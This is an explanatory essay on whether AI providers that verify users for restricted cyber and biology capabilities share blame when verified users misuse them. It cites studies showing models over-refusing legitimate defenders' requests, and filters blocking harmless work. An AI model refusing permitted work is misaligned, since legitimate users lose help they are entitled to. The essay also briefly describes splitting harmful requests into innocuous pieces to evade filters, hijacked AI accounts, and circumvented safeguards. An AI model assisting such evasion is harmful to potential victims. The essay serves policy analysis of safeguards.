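# Does verifying who may use dangerous AI capabilities make the provider an assistor of misuse?

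## The question, and four cases to test it on

Under verified access, an AI company checks who its users are and whether they qualify, then gives qualified users access to model capabilities that it refuses to everyone else. These capabilities are mostly in cybersecurity and biology, and they are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a model that can write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) can help a security team test its own systems or help a criminal break into them.

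Some users who pass the checks will use the capability to commit a serious wrong, or will lose control of their accounts to someone who does. The person who commits the wrong, the misuser, is plainly responsible. It is less clear whether the provider, the company that runs the model and decides who may use it and how, is an assistor, someone who contributes to another's wrong in a way that makes him share responsibility for it. Gun dealers, pharmacists and exporters of sensitive equipment face versions of the same question. A company that checked and approved the misuser seems closer to what he did than one that lets everybody in and can say it knew nothing about him, yet checking is also what a careful supplier would do.

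### Why the text of a request is not enough

Providers check users because the text of a request often does not show whether answering it is safe. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. In the dual-use dilemma, a provider must answer or refuse such a question even though the harm depends on who is asking and why, which the text does not establish. Refusing turns away legitimate users (over-refusal), while answering serves malicious ones too (under-refusal). Under-refusal is worse than it looks, because an attacker can break one plainly harmful request into a string of ordinary-looking questions and collect the answers.

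The problem is acute in security work because defenders study attacks as part of their job. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched the company's verified-access programme, gives “find vulnerabilities in my code” as an example. A programmer who wants to repair the code would type this, and so would a thief who has got hold of someone else's code. Only the word “my” suggests that the code belongs to the user, and the thief can type that too.

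Asking users to explain themselves does not help much, because the explanation, like the request, is only text the user typed. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their opening words. Both asked the model to use a set of cloud login details to collect files whose names suggest passwords, then erase the logs. All three models refused one request and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably deduce a user's true intent from the request, and they propose that providers judge the request's technical content instead.

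An honest explanation can also count against the person who gives it. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 prompts that student teams had typed while defending live systems against professional attackers in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which a student mentioned being on the defending side or taking part in a sanctioned contest, against 11.6% of the rest. If the prompt also contained a term such as "exploit", the models refused half the time. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also sorted the prompts by keyword, which is crude. But one explanation they offer would still apply to a better model, which is that attackers claim to have authorisation too, so a true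 claim and a false one look alike.

Over-refusal can affect people during an emergency. In July 2026 staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were investigating a break-in that an autonomous AI system had carried out. They wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands. They first tried commercial models, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines.

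Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a passport, an employer's confirmation, or a biosafety certificate, is harder to fake than a user's claims within it. Verified access relies on this, and Wybitul's design is based on it.

### The same request at different levels of access

The clearest published illustration is OpenAI's post *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026). At the time, anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Users OpenAI had approved as defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group, under stronger verification, got a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The post compares answers to two requests across these levels of access.

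In the first case, a user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a flaw that is already public, to confirm that a repair works. The ordinary version refuses or offers safer help, such as a tool that looks for vulnerable software. The version for approved defenders writes the demonstration and documents it. The user then asks to try the attack on a live machine at a given web address. The approved-defender version declines and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack for the live address and tests it on a local copy.

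The wording of that follow-up request doesn't show who owns the machine. The break-in is a routine penetration test if the owner commissioned it to find weak points, but it would normally be a crime without the owner's agreement. OpenAI says that widening access requires better assurance of the user's identity, the machines the user is targeting, and the owner's permission for the work. A passport check helps only with the first. The company also says that it still blocks approved defenders from attacking third parties' systems, which requires it to know or guess who owns each system.

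OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not mean it to be much more capable. Within months, the company had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less and to be more skilled at some advanced attack-related tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published in August under the programme's new name, reports an internal test of advanced attack-related requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with the lower level of approved access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for the higher level, completed 95.0%. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November, introduces a successor trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher sets.

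These figures matter for the question of blame. At the higher level, the company does more than grant access, since it has built a tool for the people it approves. OpenAI concedes that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks, including misuse, but holds that the benefit to defenders is worth it.

### What “verifying” covers

"Verifying users" can refer to four different acts, which happen at different times and leave the provider knowing different things.

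An identity check confirms that a person or organisation is who it says it is, but doesn't reveal what they plan to do. An eligibility check confirms that the identified applicant meets the conditions for access, such as a profession, an employer or a security standard. Much of the evidence for eligibility comes from other people or from the applicant's own word. For example, OpenAI lets organisations attest that their staff use a phishing-resistant login method.

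Granting access is a separate act, since a provider can check an applicant thoroughly and still refuse, or admit one without any check. It is also the only one of the four that gives anyone a new ability. The provider can then monitor what the user does, and warn or suspend him if necessary. This is still needed when the user passed every check at application. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, a commentary for US government managers, makes the point about logins in general: a valid login does not guarantee that what follows is safe, and an attacker with stolen credentials may at first look just like the employee they belong to.

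"You verified him" can therefore be a complaint about any of these. Blaming the provider for a careless passport check is different from blaming it for ignoring an alarm six months later. If the provider helped at all, it did so by granting access and leaving it on. The checking and monitoring are relevant to what it knew, or ought to have known, while it was helping.

The word “responsible” also has a moral and a legal meaning. A provider is morally responsible if it shares the blame for what the misuser did, and legally responsible if a court can convict it or make it pay. The two can differ, since a company might owe a fine for sloppy record-keeping that hurt nobody, or deserve blame for a harm that no statute covers. Courts also need proof, and they apply the law of a particular place. In criminal law, the misuser is the principal, and a person who helps him aids or abets the crime.

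### Four cases

Suppose a company, Calder, runs a capable model. Calder lets professional security testers use it to help write exploits, but refuses the public that help. Applicants send a passport, proof of employment and a signed promise to test only systems whose owners have agreed. Calder's staff check these documents before granting access, and automated detectors then monitor the account. In all four cases, somebody uses this access to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom, and the model's help makes a real difference to the attack. The cases differ only in Calder's dealings with the misuser.

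In case A, an impostor forges a passport and an employer's letter well enough that Calder's staff, following their usual procedure, accept them. Both checks have failed, and Calder has granted access to the misuser himself while believing him to be somebody else. It may matter a good deal how hard the forgeries were to spot, and whether a procedure Calder could reasonably have used would have exposed them.

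The applicant in case B is a real tester who forges nothing, tells the truth and means to keep his promise. Eight months later, in debt, he uses his access to attack the hospital. Calder's checks were accurate on the day it made them. Some security professionals do turn to crime. The US Justice Department's April 2026 release *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* reported four-year prison terms for two cybersecurity professionals who had carried out ransomware attacks in 2023. Their partner, from the same industry, negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims and passed the victims' confidential information to the attackers. The department's account does not involve AI, but an employment check would have given little reason to reject any of them. According to a later department release, one of the two became the negotiator's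 coworker only after the conspiracy had begun. This suggests a variant of case B in which the applicant's papers are genuine but he already plans a crime, and nobody could tell him from an honest colleague on the day of the check.

In case C the verified user is honest throughout. A thief tricks her into giving up her login and attacks the hospital from her account. Calder verified her correctly and never granted the thief anything. Criminals already make a business of stealing ordinary AI accounts. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports a warning from Google's threat researchers and the security firm Mandiant that criminals are taking over companies' access to language models, in some cases running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes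 an AI agent that attackers built to seize exposed models and use them to steal more credentials.

A verified account would be more useful to a thief, because it comes with the restricted ability and somebody else's good name. The nearest real parallel involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected users. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that an unapproved group gained access to the model in April, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had not used it for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating. Providers can make case C rarer by requiring stronger logins, and OpenAI has required individual users in its programme to use hardware security keys since September 2026. Such keys don't prevent cases A and B, where the account is the misuser's own.

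In case D, Calder's detectors flag an account several times for requests aimed at a hospital that appears in none of the user's agreed tests. An employee reads the alerts and finds them worrying, but the customer is large, the team is busy, and nobody suspends the account. Three weeks later, the attack happens. The person behind it might be an impostor, a professional gone bad or a thief, so case D can begin as any of the other three. Unlike in those cases, Calder has reason to suspect this particular user and keeps supplying him.

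### Two short answers

The strongest argument that Calder helped the misuser is that Calder let him in. Calder had judged the ability too dangerous for the public, so the misuser could not get it from Calder until Calder decided that he in particular could have it. That decision was a deliberate act, and the attack used what it supplied. Similarly, a locksmith who hands a stranger a master key cannot say that he merely failed to prevent a burglary, even if he asked for a business card first.

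One view is that Calder did its part by checking him. On this view, the misuser, not anyone at Calder, decided to attack a hospital. No supplier can read minds, and Calder took reasonable steps to find out what it could. If a supplier had to answer for every customer who lies or changes, it could supply nobody, and the hospital's own defenders would go without, as the investigators at Hugging Face did at first. It would also be perverse to treat a company that asks questions more harshly than one that deliberately avoids asking them.

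Both answers fit some of the cases badly. In case C, the person Calder let in is not the person who attacked the hospital, so the charge of letting him in needs rewording before anyone can assess it. In case D, "you checked him" is true, but the check was long ago and the answer leaves out the weeks of alerts. In case A, Calder did let the misuser in, but it was also one of the people he deceived. Case B is the awkward one because both answers start from something true. Calder admitted the man who did it, and it had checked him properly. Anyone who thinks one of these facts cancels the other has to explain how.

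## How verified access works at AI companies today

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both run verified access for cybersecurity and biology. Their published requirements show what the companies learn about an applicant before granting access. A requirement can establish who the applicant is, whether they are competent, whether a target's owner has authorized them to test it, or what their purpose is. It can also only make the applicant traceable, so that the company can find out afterwards who did what. Some requirements rely on evidence from a third party, and others on attestation, the applicant's own declaration.

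### An application to Anthropic

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page describes a programme for security professionals whose legitimate work Claude refuses. The generally available models will review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts for anyone, but a tester who wants a working exploit may need the programme. It had a single level until October 2026 and now has three tiers. Each tier relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified tester who asks about dangerous biology faces the same restrictions as everyone else.

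The tiers differ in the work they open up, the number of users and the security controls that the applicant must have. (An API key is a long password that lets a program use the model.)

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
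| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Controls the applicant attests to | Multi-factor login; new API keys at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login; new API keys at least every seven days; company accounts and devices; limits on outbound network traffic; background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
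| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer | None |

Suppose that Harrow, a penetration-testing firm with forty staff, applies for Red Team Access so that Claude will help its testers write exploits. Harrow's administrator applies from the account the firm will use, because approval does not transfer to other accounts. She gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and shows her own government photo ID. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires her to present the physical document, and she may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies, digital licences and employee badges. An outside firm, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform, for instance when somebody appeals, but keeps no copy. These steps show that the firm is registered and that the administrator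 is very probably the person on her ID.

Once Anthropic has approved the firm, the administrator can add the other testers herself, up to the limit of 75, without a new application. They must belong to the team named in the application and meet the tier's security requirements. Under the published steps, only the applicant has to provide photo ID, so Anthropic may have checked the ID of only one person in a group of 75 users, and it relies on Harrow to know the rest of its staff. An impostor like the one in case A would not need to deceive Anthropic if he could deceive Harrow into hiring him.

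To show that it does this kind of work, a testing firm needs one of the following in its own name: an accreditation such as CREST or CHECK, which outside bodies award to testing companies; full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams; authority to assign numbers in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software flaws; or recent credit in that system for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for a year, publish information about its testing services, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

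Anthropic has different requirements for a company with its own red team, the staff who attack their employer's systems to find weak points. The company must prove that it runs a serious security programme, for example with an independent audit report or a bug bounty (paid rewards for finding bugs) that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its leader, and show the testers' skill through certificates, published work or a redacted report. A government red team must give the same details about its people but doesn't have to provide proof of a security programme.

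Registrations, certifications and client references are the best evidence in the application, because someone other than the applicant vouches for most of it. Anthropic asks for links to registries and certification directories that it can check independently, and it warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These records establish competence and a track record. A year of registration and a client's reference also make it harder to invent a firm just to apply. The records are much weaker evidence of honesty, because a dishonest tester can earn a certificate in attacking systems as easily as an honest one.

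Harrow then attests to its security controls. Anthropic can enforce some of them itself. In its Console, the site where developers manage their use of the models, a Red Team workspace stays inactive until an administrator has turned off API keys, and a firm that exceeds its seat limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can't see Harrow's laptops, network or personnel files, so it relies on the firm's word for the controls there. Background checks are the control that bears most directly on case B, the genuine tester who turns to crime. Harrow attests that it runs them, but only Harrow knows the results. Most of the other controls guard against the stolen account in case C. Changing keys often limits how long a stolen key works, and a phishing-resistant login has no code that a thief could trick its owner into revealing. From 15 December 2026 Anthropic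 will require such a login for Defense Access too, and will stop accepting long-lived keys there.

An in-house or government red team must attest that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, though most of these tests have not been planned yet. The list of proofs for a testing firm does not include this attestation, although such firms work mainly on other people's systems.

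Harrow cannot use its new access for clients yet. By default, every tier covers only internal use, which means work on the firm's own code, products and infrastructure, and independent bug-hunting. Client work needs a separate approval for each service. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, Harrow's staff operate Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Harrow has to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a company officer who signs off. Anthropic also considers defensive products built on Claude if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products in which customers write the prompts.

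These rules provide traceability by keeping unverified clients away from the model and putting a named officer on record. They do not require Anthropic to confirm that a client owns the network it has hired Harrow to attack.

The provider relies on Harrow's description of its work to judge its purpose. Anthropic's prohibitions in every tier include mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last prohibition applies only to misusers who state their intent. The ban on extortion covers the ransom demand on the hospital, but a misuser can ask for help with an exploit without mentioning a ransom.

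After approving users, Anthropic learns about them mainly from what they do. By default it retains the data of everyone in the programme to detect misuse, and people review what its automated systems flag. Customers who use Claude through Google's, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services also apply to Anthropic, but most of them cannot yet use the programme on Amazon Bedrock because that service does not support human review of flags. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention may use the programme for internal work with no retention. Retained data makes users traceable, and it is the only part of the arrangement that can reveal a change of purpose after the application, if somebody reads it, as the employee in case D did. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

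Anthropic's top tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that attack power grids, flight operating systems or the networks that move money between banks, with permission, to find their weak points. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to test such systems, and that they need the access, by listing what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Officials may know things about an applicant that no public registry holds. Anthropic does not explain on its help page how the company and the government divide the decision. That would matter if an approved team later misused its access, because Anthropic would not have been alone in trusting it.

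### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI said in April that its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. The April expansion added tiers for customers willing to authenticate themselves as defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive rollout of Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. Since August, OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for penetration testing and exploit development.

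The effect of each access tier now depends on the model. According to OpenAI's help page, Blue users get fewer refusals on several general models but still face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Red users get fewer refusals on those two as well, and they can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. They need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

An individual can apply only for Blue and must be at least 18. She must first secure her account, which requires a paid plan and two secure sign-in methods, including at least one hardware security key. Persona then checks her identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, know-your-customer checks like those banks run on new clients, and signals such as the health of her device. These steps establish her identity and protect her account from thieves.

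The published checklist does not require a certificate, an employer's letter or proof of past work. Anthropic's lowest tier is similar. An individual shows photo ID, describes her security work, attests to the login controls and accepts the terms. Both companies may check applicants more thoroughly than they announce. But going by what they publish, their lowest tiers require outside evidence of an applicant's name, while her claim to be a defender rests on little more than her own account.

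For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes an intake form, a check by Persona that the business is genuine, and then OpenAI's own eligibility and suitability checks. The company names some of the factors it weighs, including risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. That last factor concerns the good an applicant might do rather than whether OpenAI can trust it. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI publishes no list of accepted proofs, and according to its troubleshooting guide, support staff cannot give details of the checks behind a failed verification. A published list would show impostors what to forge, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the checks were reasonable, and a good part of Calder's defence in case A depends on whether they were.

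OpenAI makes up some of the difference with technical controls. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, so every user logs in through the employer's system. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must by default connect from approved network addresses. Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it, and anyone who signs in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a ChatGPT account must then switch it on before making a request. OpenAI cannot use these controls to see whose network a tester is attacking, but they record which customer deliberately asked for fewer refusals, which would make it harder for that customer to give an innocent explanation afterwards.

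OpenAI relies on customers' promises to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Its August announcement lists "legal attestations" among the ways it controls access. OpenAI also bars approved customers from sharing access with their own clients. Security vendors that want to build the models into their services can apply to a separate partner programme. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported the programme's launch.

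### Biology

OpenAI's biology programmes admit organisations, and individual scientists get access through their employers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* covers select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security controls and the intended use, then lets its models answer in more detail while still blocking anything to do with weaponisation. In April 2026 the company released GPT‑Rosalind, a specialised model that *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes as a tool for biology and drug discovery. Since September, eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply for access. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application page from the model's preview period, lists beneficial use as the first criterion, beginning with whether the organisation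 does legitimate scientific research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends access to vetted partners who are building defences against biological threats.

The scheme for OpenAI's general models has the fullest set of terms. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant to have a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to the organisation, the authority to apply on its behalf, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. This is a better test of purpose than anything in the cybersecurity programmes, because OpenAI can compare the stated purpose with what the institution is publicly known to do. For example, a question about viral surface proteins would be odd from an accounting firm but not from a vaccine institute. The test cannot catch an employee of the vaccine institute whose purpose differs from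 his employer's.

OpenAI makes the institution responsible for that problem. On the application form, the institution ticks the warranties (contractual promises that a statement is true) that apply to it. One covers channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund. If someone uses the access in breach of the terms and this gives a third party a claim against OpenAI, the institution pays, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to do so.

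All of these protections begin as declarations on a form. The reporting duty is still useful, because the institution sees its staff at work and OpenAI does not. The indemnity is evidence that OpenAI foresees claims from people harmed by a verified user. It determines whether OpenAI or the institution pays for those claims, but doesn't affect whether OpenAI shares the blame.

Anthropic has opened less access. According to its *Expanding support for scientists*, Claude Fable, its most capable generally available line, will keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in those fields have to use the Opus models instead. The company is building an access programme for life scientists with the US government and has enrolled its first participants. In September, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described it as an invite-only Life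 Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* confirms that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, is available only through trusted access programmes. When access is by invitation, Anthropic first picks someone it already has reason to trust and then opens the model to them, so it cannot say that the user sought it out.

### June 2026: a condition Anthropic could not check

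Anthropic also began its cybersecurity work by invitation, sharing Mythos from April 2026 with a limited group of companies and institutions under Project Glasswing. By June the group included about 200 firms, among them Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

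Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national-security export controls, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order followed a report that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic thought the finding was too minor to justify the suspension.

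The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut both models to everybody because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It could presumably have identified foreign nationals on its own staff from employment records, but not among the hundreds of millions of people to whom it had offered Fable 5. Even the Glasswing partners, which Anthropic had chosen by name, lost access, since knowing that a customer is Cisco does not reveal the citizenship of the engineer using the model.

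The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the government's request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the episode, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, concludes that AI developers and their customers should now consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

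A provider cannot enforce a condition at the point of access if it cannot check whether people meet it. It can refuse everybody, as Anthropic did, or admit people on their word and deal with any breaches it discovers. Anthropic's current identity checks would help it verify nationality, but not for every user. A passport shows its holder's nationality, but the company also accepts driver's licences, which often do not, and it may never see a document from most of the users a customer's administrator adds.

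The rule that a tester may attack only systems whose owners have agreed is even harder to check than nationality, which is printed on a passport. Governments keep no register of who has agreed to a penetration test, on which machines and until what date. That information is in private contracts between testers and clients. Anthropic and OpenAI both impose the rule anyway, and neither closed its programme over its inability to verify it. This is partly because a single foreign user would have put Anthropic in breach of a government order, whereas the consent rule is the company's own and it can tolerate some failures. In practice the rule works as a promise by the user, backed by monitoring and the threat of removal. A provider can fairly say in its defence that the misuser broke his word, but not that it had made sure of the owner's consent.

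### Wrongful refusals and unequal access

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that it set Fable 5's filters to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. Users complained that the safeguards were too broad, and the new filter Anthropic trained during the June shutdown flagged innocent coding requests even more often. Verified access is the remedy for defenders blocked in this way. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said that Daybreak Blue fixed the gap that had left Hugging Face's investigators without a usable commercial model. He added that the controls that matter are in the customer's own systems, where the customer can limit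 what an AI agent reaches.

The remedy can fail too. In the OpenAI user forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user whose paid subscription still appeared eligible reported losing access and then failing a new Persona check. After he turned on stronger account security, the system no longer let him start the check. Another user reported the same problem and doubted that support staff could help, since they could not influence the result. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had ended access for a limited set of users, and it now acknowledges the error as its own and apologises in its troubleshooting guide. Those users still had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. Accounts of misuse would not normally include such cases, but a user who loses access during an incident may be unable to protect a system that an attacker is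 already inside.

Other people are excluded before any check takes place. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals apply for the tier that covers penetration testing and exploit development, so an independent researcher with a long record of finding serious flaws cannot apply, while a registered firm whose best credential is one recent CVE credit can. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. A new testing firm with no accreditation, however skilled, must wait until its registration is a year old to qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access by the small-firm route. These rules benefit the provider because they are easy to administer and easy to defend after something goes wrong.

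To widen access, OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, along with training and technical help for organisations that defend systems others depend on. The company has also set up partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. The subsidy addresses the cost of the models, but it does not help a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software in a country that Daybreak does not serve, even though attackers can target that software from anywhere.

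## Proposed designs: customer checks, vouching institutions and access tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own rules for verified access, and each decides what to check and whom to remove. Researchers have proposed designs that would also involve universities, hosting platforms or governments. Several copy know-your-customer (KYC) rules from banking. Banks have had to check their customers for decades, and courts and regulators have had to decide how much weight to give those checks when a customer turns out to be a criminal.

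### What banks must do, and what it protects them from

The US rules for banks rest on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the Patriot Act of 2001. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) summarises the duties. A bank must identify each new customer and, if the customer is a company, the people who own or control it. It rates each customer's risk and checks the riskier ones more closely, for instance by asking where their money comes from. It then monitors the account and reports suspicious activity to the government, without having to prove a crime first.

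The US identification rule requires a bank to have a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, so accepting a good forgery does not by itself break the rule. Calder would want to be treated the same way in case A, where its staff accept an impostor's forged papers.

US law protects a bank from lawsuits over reporting a customer, but not from a charge that it helped the customer break the law. British law offers more protection. A bank that suspects it is about to move criminal money can report this and ask for consent. If the authorities agree, or do not refuse within seven working days, the bank can go ahead without committing a money-laundering offence, and the authorities have in effect taken part in the decision. The AI designs below would have providers review and suspend accounts, but they include no office whose consent would protect a provider that kept a suspicious account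 open.

When a customer turns out to be a criminal, the law treats the bank's own failures separately from the customer's crime. In 2014 JPMorgan Chase agreed to forfeit $1.7 billion over its dealings with Bernard Madoff, who had run his investment fraud through an account there. Its London staff had told the British authorities that his returns looked too good to be true, but the bank filed no report in the United States. Prosecutors accused it of breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, not of taking part in the fraud. TD Bank, by contrast, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money as well as to compliance failures, after some employees had taken gift cards from a launderer and others had helped criminals with their accounts.

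The difference is mostly about knowledge. To convict a bank of laundering, US prosecutors must show it knew the money came from crime, though deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowing. Victims who sue a bank for helping a fraud usually have to prove that it actually knew of the fraud, and a breach of the KYC rules alone does not give them a claim. It can be hard to say what an organisation knows. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Other US courts have been more cautious about this, but it would matter to a company where one team checks passports and another reviews alerts.

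Nobody knows how much crime the rules stop, but Egan and Heim cite estimates that they cost $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of such money. Seizures are a narrow measure of the benefits because they leave out criminals whom the checks deterred and reports that helped the police solve a case without recovering any money. So the AI designs modelled on KYC copy a system whose benefits are plausible but largely unmeasured.

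Banking also shows how people respond to enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Egan and Heim write that after a $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply and customers became more evasive. Because banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split larger sums into smaller ones. Congress has since made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Attackers can similarly try to get past a model's filters by breaking a harmful question into innocent-looking ones.

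### Credentials matched to the answer

Wybitul counters that attack by attaching the check to the content of the model's reply. Software sorts each reply into a category as the model writes it, and each category has its own credential requirement. In his biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. Splitting up a question no longer helps an attacker much, because the system withholds the pieces of the answer too.

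The provider runs the checks but mostly relies on credentials that others issue. Commercial identity services cost less than $2 per user, and Wybitul values them mainly as a deterrent and for the trail they leave for investigators. If the software classifies a reply as restricted with high confidence, it refuses and names the credential the user needs. If its confidence is low, it can let the model answer and log the exchange for review. Users who repeatedly break the rules can face tighter limits.

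Wybitul gauges the burden using a deliberately crude version in which every question about pathogens requires verification. From published data on how people use Claude, he estimates that this would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he puts wrongful refusals by an existing safety filter at around 0.5%. The burden would fall unevenly, since a virologist might face the check all day and most other people never would.

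The proposal does not settle who answers for a mistake. If the software fails to recognise a restricted reply and gives it to an unverified user, the fault lies with the provider, which chose the software and set its thresholds. Responsibility is harder to assign when a certificate holder misuses a reply. The authority that certified him judged that he could handle dangerous organisms safely, and probably never considered what an AI model should tell him. The provider decided that the certificate was good enough for access to restricted replies, so it has to defend that decision.

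Wybitul also acknowledges that the system would link users' real names to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. He recommends clear privacy policies and logging methods that protect privacy. He notes that some countries have no equivalent of the certificates, and suggests that providers review researchers there by hand in the meantime.

### Institutions that vouch for their researchers

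A certificate reveals little about a person's plans, but an employer may know more. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) applies this idea to biological design tools, which are AI models that predict or propose proteins and genomes. A researcher applies through her university, company or research institute. The institution confirms her identity and role, checks that she is not on a government exclusion list, such as a sanctions list, and vouches that her proposed use is legitimate. The provider decides which institutions to trust and sets stricter requirements for more dangerous models. It might look for a biosafety committee or a good compliance record.

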